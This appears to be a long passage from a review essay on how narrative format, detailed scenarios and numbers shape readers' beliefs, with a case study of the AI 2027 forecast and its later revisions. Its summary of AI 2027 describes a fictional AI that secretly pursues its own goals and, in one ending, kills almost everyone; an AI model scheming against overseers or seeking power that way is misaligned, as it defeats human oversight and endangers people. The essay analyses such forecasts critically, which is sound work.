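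These comparisons don't show that absorption caused the beliefs, because people who already think malls are dangerous may find such a story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier. Those earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed, and the more absorbed students changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. Green and Brock do not list the frequency of stabbings among the beliefs that changed.

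They managed to change how absorbed people were only in their fourth experiment. Students read a fable-like story about a boy and his dog, starving on an iceberg, neither of whom will kill the other for food. Some read it normally, and others looked for words too difficult for a nine-year-old. Those looking for difficult words scored 59 for absorption, against 64 for the normal readers, and agreed less with statements such as "A person should lay down their life for their best friend" (4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 SD). People who had not read the story scored 4.50.

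This is causal evidence, but it is weak. The word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well, and the difference in beliefs became less certain when the researchers adjusted for that. More importantly, the beliefs were about loyalty and friendship, so there is no way to say that a student who scored 4.86 was further from the truth than one who scored 4.50.

For the best-known result, students went back through the murder story after the second experiment and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 on average and the more absorbed half 4.1. Green and Brock took this as a sign that absorption weakens doubt. But they had planted no errors in the text, and the story was true, so the readers who circled more were not obviously better judges. To show that absorption makes people miss mistakes, a researcher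 would have to plant some and count how many each group found.

In all four experiments, some students were told that the story was fact and others that it was fiction, and this made no reliable difference to their absorption or their beliefs. That is reasonable for the iceberg story, since a fable can teach loyalty as well as a piece of history can. But the label should affect estimates of how often stabbings happen, because a real murder is at least slight evidence of that and an invented one isn't. In the first experiment, among students who correctly remembered which version they had read, those told the story was fiction gave higher estimates of violence. The later experiments did not repeat that result, but they also didn't find higher estimates among students told the story was fact. Readers can also pick up specific false beliefs from fiction, for example that mental illness is contagious.

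### What the pooled studies show

Researchers have since used the scale widely. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis of 76 articles as evidence of its usefulness. In those articles, people who were more absorbed in a story held more beliefs and attitudes consistent with it. The correlation was 0.26 for beliefs and 0.44 for attitudes, so absorption accounts for about 7% of the variation in beliefs and 19% in attitudes. The correlation with feelings was stronger, at 0.57. Stories seem to change attitudes, which are judgements of how good or bad something is, more easily than judgements of fact.

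These figures compare readers who were more and less absorbed. Other meta-analyses compare people who were exposed to a story with people who were not. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies) and 0.19 for attitudes (40 studies), or about 0.35 and 0.39 SD. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled experiments on films, television and radio drama and found effects of 0.32 SD for beliefs and 0.28 SD for attitudes. By the rough conversion used earlier for repetition, 0.32 SD would raise a credence of 10% to about 16%.

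The effects are probably smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 SD in laboratories but only 0.11 SD in field experiments, which their data could not distinguish from zero. People in a laboratory watch because the experimenter asked them to, while people at home are often distracted by their phones. Studies that waited more than a day before measuring still found an effect of 0.20 SD, but nearly every study that measured the same people twice found a decline. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies on health, found a smaller overall effect, a correlation of 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect in that analysis, but printed ones did not.

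These results don't isolate the effect of format, because a plain leaflet might have taught people the same things as the drama. That would require comparing a story with a non-story that has equivalent content, and Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. Stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not significant for any outcome. For attitudes, the most studied outcome, the estimate was 0.44 SD with an interval from −0.54 to 1.43, so stories could be far better or considerably worse. A separate meta-analysis of 14 studies found that stories did better than non-stories on attitudes and intentions but not on beliefs.

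At most, this evidence suggests that stories change how strongly people believe a claim, and that a plain message with the same content would probably change it about as much. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. If so, *AI 2027* mainly gained readers by being a story, and those who finished it may believe its forecast no more firmly than if they had finished an equally informative report.

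### Stories against statistics

Comparing a story with a statistic is different, because the two seldom provide the same evidence. A survey of a thousand companies is much better evidence of whether AI is replacing accountants than an interview with one accountant who lost her job. A reader whose beliefs shift as much after the interview as after the survey is giving the interview too much weight.

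*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found stories more persuasive than most alternatives, but the evidence was mixed when the alternative was statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, offers a possible explanation. It links statistics more closely to beliefs and attitudes, which it treats as mainly matters of thinking, and stories more closely to intentions, which it treats as more emotional. On that account, forecasters who want people to hold accurate credences should give them numbers rather than stories, which better suit campaigners who want people to act.

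Stories can affect beliefs for longer than statistics do, which complicates that advice. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people information about invented products, either as a statistic covering many reviews or as the story of a single review, and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. After a day, the effect of the statistic had faded by 73% and the effect of the story by 32%. If a statistic and a story about AI each raised a reader's credence from 10% to 20%, and their effects faded at those rates, her credence the next day would be about 13% after the statistic and about 17% after the story.

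Forecast documents often put the story first and the probabilities in an appendix. A reader who weighed both sensibly on the day could remember the story but not the numbers a week later. This may be why the reader mentioned earlier took 2027, the year in the story, to be the team's forecast.

### The same facts in two styles

Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, came closer to isolating the effect of presentation. They asked 2,346 people in the United States to rate how harmful current levels of CO2 are for the environment, from 0 to 100, before and after reading one short text. The text stressed the harm done by CO2, stressed its benefits, or reached no conclusion, and was written in either a scientific or an unscientific style. The researchers had ChatGPT write all six texts, and checked that the scientific and unscientific versions of each message were about equally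 long and gave the same number of facts in the same order.

The content of the texts mattered a great deal. Texts about harm raised the average rating from 64 to 70, texts about benefits lowered it from 65 to 46, and inconclusive texts left it unchanged. Banerjee and Momsen stress that the texts about benefits had the larger effect. Much of that difference probably comes from the upper limit of the rating scale. Among people who began at 70 or below, texts about harm raised ratings by 11 points and texts about benefits lowered them by 12. People who began above 70 averaged about 86, so their ratings could fall much further than they could rise, and texts about benefits lowered them by 24 points.

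Style mattered much less. The reassuring text lowered ratings by 20.5 points in the unscientific style and 16.5 in the scientific one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For the alarming text, the two styles differed by about one point. Style had its clearest effect on people who were already relatively unconcerned. The unscientific reassurance moved them by 15 points and the scientific version by 10. The abstract's claim that the unscientific style has a stronger effect is true of the averages, but the evidence for it is weak and comes mainly from dividing people by their starting views.

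A sober, scientific text about the benefits of CO2 still lowered readers' concern by 16.5 points, so its style did little to protect them from its one-sided choice of facts. A technical-looking AI report that leaves out the evidence against its conclusion could have the same effect.

The experiment has limits as a test of stories. Its "narratives" tie facts together into a conclusion, but they have no characters or suspense to absorb readers. The question people answered, how harmful CO2 is, mixes a judgement about facts with one about seriousness. And although people's beliefs changed, neither the content nor the style of what they had read significantly changed how much of a tedious number-spotting task they did to earn donations for a carbon-offset charity.

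### The As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system with which people write stories about their own lives under some future risk. A participant fills in a form about her circumstances. One AI agent writes an opening in which the event reaches her, a second predicts how it would affect her, and a third turns both into a plot. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, a fourth agent suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore.

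The first experiment had 1,007 participants and covered the risk of a cut in science funding. Participants using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second had 894 participants and covered the risk of a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the topic, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

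Afterwards, everyone rated how close the issue felt, using items such as "Levels of scientific funding feel relevant to my life", and answered questions about policy. The table shows the system's effect in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
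| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was nearly the same in both experiments, but the effect on policy support was large for satellite security and slight for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Consistent with this, the system increased closeness among people who called themselves familiar with science funding but had almost no effect on their policy views. Among those unfamiliar with it, the system raised policy support by 0.32 SD compared with the expert's story.

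In the science experiment, the comparison was not entirely fair because the expert's story described a success of research, a girl cured of cancer by an immunotherapy, while the participants' own stories described the harm from cutting research. The satellite experiment made a fairer comparison because both groups dealt with the everyday effects of an attack. But the participants had spent several minutes writing about themselves while the comparison group had only read, and the researchers did not test the parts of the system separately.

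Absorption played a smaller role than transportation theory would suggest. Ashkinaze and colleagues pooled both experiments and estimated how much of the effect on policy views passed through closeness and how much through absorption. Closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD, closeness leading to absorption for 0.05 SD, and absorption alone for none of the effect. These estimates assume that closeness comes first and produces absorption. A transportation theorist would probably put absorption first, and the experiments can't settle the order because people answered all the questions in one sitting and weren't randomly assigned to feel close or absorbed.

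The participants' comments describe a trade-off that also affects AI scenarios. Concrete detail helped some of them imagine the event but gave others something specific to reject. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the story working and for it failing. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people were so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Separate research examines whether added detail makes a scenario seem more or less probable.

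### Why closeness is not credence

Neither experiment measured how likely people thought the event was. A person can give the highest score to "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally" while thinking that no cuts will happen. An event that feels closer might also seem more probable, since psychologists count unlikelihood as one kind of distance, along with distance in time and space.

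It helps to separate two probabilities:

chance that the event harms me = chance of the event × chance that it harms me if it happens

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance of a major satellite attack in the next five years, and a 30% chance that such an attack would disrupt her life. The overall chance of disruption is then 0.6%. While writing her story, she realises that her card payments and her route to work depend on satellites, and she raises the 30% to 90%. She still puts the chance of an attack at 2%, but the overall chance of disruption has tripled to 1.8%, so it would be reasonable for her to feel closer to the issue and to want more money spent on it.

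Among participants in the satellite experiment who said what had worked, about a third described noticing how much they relied on satellites. That is learning rather than distortion, even though a story prompted it. An AI scenario could likewise lead someone to consider for the first time which parts of her job a machine could do. But if it also made her think such machines were more likely to arrive by 2028, that would be distortion, because imagining her own office gives her no evidence about when they will arrive.

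Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make an invented risk feel as relevant as a real one. A person might then correctly work out how the event would affect her without asking whether anyone expects it to happen.

### Gripped, with the right odds

A passenger becomes completely absorbed in an account of an air crash the night before she flies. When a friend asks how likely her flight is to crash, she correctly says the chance is far below one in a million, but she takes the train anyway. The story changed what she felt and did, but it did not distort her credence by the definition used here, because her credence is still correct.

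She is a problem for the strong form of transportation theory, in which an absorbed reader adopts the story's picture of the world. She fits a weaker form, in which a story changes what comes to mind and how it feels, but changes beliefs only when the reader has nothing better to consult. Green and Brock's stabbing estimates also fit the weaker form. Few students know how often people die in stabbings, so they had to guess, and a murder was fresh in their minds. The participants who already knew about science funding fit it too, since writing the story made the issue feel closer without changing what they supported. If the weaker form is right, stories are especially likely to sway readers of AI forecasts, because most readers have no figure of their own and even experts disagree about the right one.

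If a forecaster printed "we give this about 10%" beside the story, readers could probably repeat the figure correctly if asked straight away, but people can repeat a number without believing it. Bets are a better test of belief, because someone who really puts a forecast at 10% should turn down a bet on it that pays 5 to 1 and accept one that pays 15 to 1. A researcher should also ask again the next day, when much of the number's effect may have gone and most of the story's effect may remain. None of the experiments described here gave readers the correct odds together with a gripping story and then checked whether the absorbed readers still believed those odds.

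### Good and bad evidence inside the same story

These studies also seldom vary the quality of the evidence in a story. Green and Brock used one story about a murder and one about an iceberg. Banerjee and Momsen varied which way the facts pointed, but not how well supported they were. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the same event for everyone in an experiment. These studies can show that a story influences people, but not whether it makes them worse at telling a well-supported claim from a poorly supported one.

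If absorbed readers argue back less, as transportation theory holds, a story should help weak claims the most, because those are the claims that arguing back would have damaged. Suppose a forecast says that AI will do most bookkeeping within five years. In one version of a story, the heroine's manager shows her the results of trials at 200 firms. In the other, he shows her a single demonstration by the company selling the software. Two more groups read the same evidence in a plain report. The plain report might raise readers' belief in the forecast from 10% to 30% with the trials and to 12% with the demonstration. If the story reduces doubt, it might raise their belief to 32% and 25%. The gap between good and bad evidence would shrink from 18 points to 7, which is a negative *d* in the earlier equation.

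The nearest existing result comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on explanations. The 320 participants judged whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and most also saw a written explanation of it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw an explanation followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The explanations were short and had no plot or characters, so the experiment tests fluent justification more than absorption in a story.

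## Detailed scenarios and how probable they seem

Turning a forecast into a story adds events as well as style, and each added event makes it less likely that everything will happen as told. But readers often find the detailed version more probable, because it explains how the outcome could come about. Psychologists have found this effect in professional forecasters as well as students. It is a strong reason to suspect that scenarios such as *AI 2027* lead people to overestimate how likely the predicted events are, though experimenters have tested the effect mostly on single sentences.

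### What detail does to the odds

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, such as an AI company automating its coding and a rival government stealing the system, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A reader who takes the steps one at a time finds each one likely, and may finish the story thinking the whole scenario is about 80% likely without working out the combined chance. That chance would be about 35% if each step had a 90% chance, and about 60% if each had a 95% chance.

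Sceptics can misuse the same calculation. The 11% is the chance of that particular story, but its ending could also come about in other ways. If those have a combined chance of 25%, the ending has a 36% chance, and someone who gives it only 11% is too doubtful. Anyone multiplying the steps must also estimate the chance of each one assuming the earlier steps have happened. For example, once AI systems do all of a company's coding, they are much more likely to take over its research soon afterwards. Someone who gives each of the ten steps the 50% it seems to deserve today, and multiplies, gets 0.1%, which is far too low if the same rapid progress would bring about all ten.

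### The conjunction fallacy

The probability that two events both happen can never exceed the probability of either one. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy, which *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated in many experiments. In the most famous one, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The great majority thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. When the description was cut to "31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by how well an outcome fits what they know, and adding feminism improves the fit.

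Details can also raise belief by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman described Mr. P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, and asked students to rank what a police investigation might conclude. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and some lists added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The share of students who ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict was 23% when the list gave no motive and 50% when it did. In similar problems, a motive had this effect when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely, and was not something people would have thought of themselves.

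The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. By comparison, repeating a claim roughly doubles the odds people give that it is true.

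Other pairs of events produced smaller differences. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and at 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. Students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

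Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. The group that read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story was persuasive. Alternatively, the other group may have guessed too low because its members did not think of Poland, in which case the detail reminded people of a real route to the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. The difference matters for judging AI scenarios. A reader who has never thought about AI systems doing AI research may reasonably raise her credence in rapid progress when a story mentions that possibility, but she should not give the story a higher credence than she gives rapid progress.

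The experiment also did not measure whether people who read about the invasion became more confident of a suspension by any route. A consistent person would judge a suspension at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together, but Tversky and Kahneman warn against assuming that people are consistent in this way. Someone might therefore find *AI 2027* quite believable as a story and still give a low probability to superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

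### How robust is the fallacy?

Critics have argued that much of the fallacy comes from how people interpret the questions. People may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because otherwise the speaker would have no reason to list the two separately. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by adding "whether or not" she was a feminist, offering bets and explaining the rule, but none of these helped much with Linda. In another experiment, they avoided the word "probability" and had students choose among sequences of green and red rolls of a die. Of the 125 students who stood to win a real $25 if their sequence came up, 65% chose a sequence that was another option with one roll added, and so was necessarily less likely.

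Gigerenzer (1991), a psychologist and leading critic of this research programme, objected that many statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency, and so would not accept that a claim about a single person such as Linda has a probability. He also argued that the error largely disappears when people are asked about frequencies. The first objection has little force against AI forecasts, because forecasters attach probabilities to single events, and anyone who pays more for a bet on two events both happening than for a bet on one of them is wasting money, whatever probability means.

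Tversky and Kahneman's own results support the point about frequencies. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first.

| Version of the heart-attack question | Students making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
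| Percentages, also asking how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, also asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

Among advanced students who had taken a statistics course, 28% made the error even with the first version. The fallacy is therefore common under some conditions and fairly rare under others, and Tversky and Kahneman say they chose their problems to bring it out.

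People read AI scenarios in conditions like those that produce the conjunction fallacy. They see the story without the shorter claim beside it, nobody asks them to estimate the parts separately, and they are judging a single future rather than a group of cases, such as 100 men in a survey. A forecaster could improve these conditions by asking readers to picture 100 ways the next decade might go, then estimate in how many of them AI systems automate AI research, and in how many of those a rival government also steals the system.

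### Imagining an outcome, and treating it as true

Simply picturing an outcome may also lead readers to expect it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easy to picture.

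Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed a different explanation. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and consider how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that fits it and neglect the alternatives, and some of the resulting confidence remains afterward. Reading a scenario involves making the same temporary assumption throughout.

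If Koehler is right, a second scenario keeps readers from believing too firmly in the first only if it differs on the point in question. *AI 2027* has two endings, one disastrous and one more hopeful, but both follow from the same events, in which AI research speeds up enormously during 2027. Readers who imagine both endings therefore consider different outcomes without considering a different arrival date for advanced AI.

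Businesses have used scenarios as forecasting advice for decades, and they do not always help. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts and production decisions*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that people forecasting demand for a product could do worse when they received a best-case and a worst-case story along with the sales history. The stories competed for their attention with the sales history, which was better information. Few readers of an AI scenario have a comparable record.

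Printing a probability beside the story may help some readers more than others. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decision Makers Varying in Numeracy*, gave people forecasts of events such as attacks, with a stated likelihood and a written account of the evidence. People who were good with numbers relied more on the stated likelihood, while others relied more on the account. When there was an account, people made better use of a likelihood given as a percentage than of one given as a frequency or in words. This is consistent with the heart-attack results, since counting cases helps people see that one group contains another, while a percentage is easier to read and apply.

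### *AI 2027*: a forecast written as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed scenario about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had published a scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that many readers later found impressively accurate. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Their co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

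The story begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI systems are speeding up its own research, and later that year the Chinese government combines the country's AI developers into one effort. In 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. The next model codes better than any human, and its successor outperforms human researchers and secretly pursues its own goals. When the successor's misbehaviour leaks to the press, a small committee must decide whether to pause. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain rebuilds its models so people can monitor them, and humanity survives with a handful of people holding enormous power.

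AI 2027 is written as a story because its authors found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and wanted theirs to be concrete, even though a story shows only one possibility. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that version and started again. For the strange events of 2027, they ran war games in which people played the governments and companies involved, and took ideas from what the players did. More than 100 people commented on a draft.

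Kokotajlo distinguished this from fiction in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. He said that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, but that it is valuable "to at least try to actually just predict what's going to happen". He considers fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. But he said that, once the events were settled, Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining.

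By the definitions used here, the choice of events is content and Alexander's rewriting is mostly format, so the rewriting could distort readers' beliefs even if the events were chosen with good intentions. Researchers could measure its effect by giving one group the published version and another group the same events in plain prose, then comparing how probable each group thinks the events are. Nobody seems to have done this.

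### The year in the title

Most people first encountered the forecast through its title, though the authors' medians were later than 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, said that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year and because "it would be annoying to change". Others on the team, including Alexander, had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a 20% chance of things moving at least that quickly.

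The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of two authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
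| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

A forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive and still expect it to come later. For an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median falls in late 2028, and there is a 65% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

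Readers and journalists missed this distinction. When the team published a new model around the turn of 2026, articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers compared the old likeliest year with new dates that were not likeliest years. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and measuring from 2027 instead adds a year to the delay. The team complained that several of the articles implied it had been confident of 2027.

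Kokotajlo told Sun in 2025 that some people thought the team was more confident than it was, but that most did not seem to make this mistake. By November 2025 the team had added a note to the top of *AI 2027* explaining that its medians were later than 2027. In the comments on an AI Futures Project post, one reader told Kokotajlo that the number 2027 had "for better or worse" become the team's claim to fame. Nobody has surveyed readers to see how many took the title as the forecast.

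Choosing the likeliest year was defensible, because a story needs some date and a median would have been just as specific. The title did more harm, because people could repeat it without the range of dates and still sound accurate. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), could confuse readers in a different way. It describes what the team thinks governments should do, and is labelled a recommendation. In that story governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and without their intervention it would have arrived in 2030. A reader who assumed that both titles gave forecast dates would think the team had moved its forecast thirteen years later.

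### What critics object to

The main text of *AI 2027* reads like a thriller, as Marcus complained, and does not attach probabilities to its events, so readers cannot tell which ones the authors consider likely. The authors researched growth in computing power in detail, but when they asked people in Washington about politics, Kokotajlo admits, nobody knew what would happen. The story presents Vice President Vance's victory in the 2028 election as definitely as the growth of data centres, though Kokotajlo says the team isn't confident that Vance will even run. An earlier draft had California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becoming law, and the authors changed it after the bill failed.

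Some critics object to the format itself. Sun reports that Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang think *AI 2027* hides how much people can still influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make disaster seem inevitable. She also cites Ben Recht, who thinks forecasts of this kind mix evidence with advocacy. The writer titotal argued that errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model made the story's apparent certainty dangerous. Sun doubts many of the predictions but likes the format, and notes that people who write down dates risk public embarrassment if they are wrong.

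The story also has unusually few setbacks. Real projects run into shortages, lawsuits and mistakes that nobody planned for, and such surprises delay projects more often than they speed them up. A writer who asks at each point what is most likely to happen next will leave out nearly all of them, because each is unlikely. The story can therefore move faster than its author expects the world to, even if every step is the author's best guess. Kokotajlo accepts the general point, saying that the chance of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but expects real events to broadly resemble the scenario.

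He hoped people would write enough other scenarios to show readers a branching tree of futures. The team's contest attracted about 15 entries, most of them poor. So far, then, most readers have seen one detailed scenario and few alternatives, and Koehler's review suggests this will make them too confident.

### What writing a scenario is good for

The best argument for scenarios is that writing one makes forecasters confront questions that a general claim lets them avoid. While working on an earlier, unpublished scenario, Kokotajlo realised that when one AI company pulls ahead, its rivals have a reason to demand regulation. In one of the war games for *AI 2027*, players asked their advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. Treaties became easier to enforce because each side could question the other's leaders. A president also used the machines to test his own officials' loyalty, which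 led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had not considered this before the game.

These are also the kinds of detail that Tversky and Kahneman found most misleading, namely causes that explain a great deal and would not have occurred to the audience. An insight about lie detectors may rightly make a forecaster think an arms treaty more feasible, but a reader who meets it in a finished story may also come to think the whole story more likely. The writer gained from comparing several versions of events, while the reader sees only the chosen one. The argument is therefore a better reason to write scenarios than to give them to the public as forecasts.

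Detail also has some value for readers. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. *AI 2027* describes what its authors think a rapid change would look like, which the statement "AGI some time between 2026 and 2050" does not.

Dated details also let people check a forecast. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to post a wrong answer at length and then improve it. titotal examined the AI 2027 team's model and code, and gave the team a chance to respond. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to that model. The story's popularity contributed to this, since titotal had planned to ignore the work but examined it because it kept spreading. The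 same errors in an obscure report would probably have gone uncorrected for longer.

### How the story has fared

Few other forecasters have checked their predictions against events as thoroughly as the AI 2027 authors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the AI 2027 authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI software research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue at the leading AI companies, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

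Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, repeated the exercise in August and put the pace at 70% to 90%. They judged the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter less so. China had not merged its AI projects, the leading companies were less secure than OpenBrain was in the story, and a survey found less public concern about AI than they had expected. They called this last prediction their biggest error but suspected they had chosen a poor measure.

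The forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the story's schedule. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. They now all think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give AGI, in the sense used in the table, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The team had not applied that assumption consistently before August, so the new forecasts are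 not strictly comparable with the earlier medians.

The exact story of *AI 2027* was therefore already false by the summer of 2026, since China had not done what it described, but its authors thought its central prediction had become more likely. A reader who treated the story as a single claim would have had to reject all of it in August, which would have been a mistake because one failed detail is weak evidence against the rest. A commenter on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic's rival forecast of slower AI progress, similarly argued that critics who predict the details of *AI 2027* will fail are not doing anything very impressive, because those details are likely to be wrong even if the forecast is broadly right.

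Other people who follow the evidence closely are less convinced by the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as their baseline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they are not evidence about whether progress will stall at the next stage for lack of data in other fields. *AI 2027* covers that later stage in a few months of story time, and readers who accept the evidence for faster research may carry their confidence over to the rest of the story.

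Even if the central prediction comes true in 2027, the story may still have made its early readers too confident. Someone who finished it in April 2025 convinced that superhuman AI was coming in 2027 was much surer than its authors, who had the same evidence and more.

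## Numbers, charts and stated uncertainty

Critics who dislike *AI 2027* as a thriller are often kinder about its appendices, which contain ranges of dates, formulas and computer code. But a technical presentation may not solve the problems of a dramatic one, because people can also believe a number or a chart more firmly than its evidence warrants. The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* was about its code. Experiments on technical formats have had mixed results. The choice between words and numbers can help or hurt a forecaster, and a popular finding about how persuasive graphs are did not replicate.

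### Words, numbers and reputations

Reviews of how people use probability words put "unlikely" at about 20%, so a forecaster could use either expression for the same belief. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how the choice affects a forecaster's credibility when the unlikely event occurs. They gave 291 people a volcanologist's forecast about whether a lava flow would reach a certain distance. Some read that this was "unlikely", others that it had a "20% likelihood", and others saw both expressions. The lava then went that far. The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, but lost the most after saying "unlikely" and the least after giving only the number. Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" did little to help.

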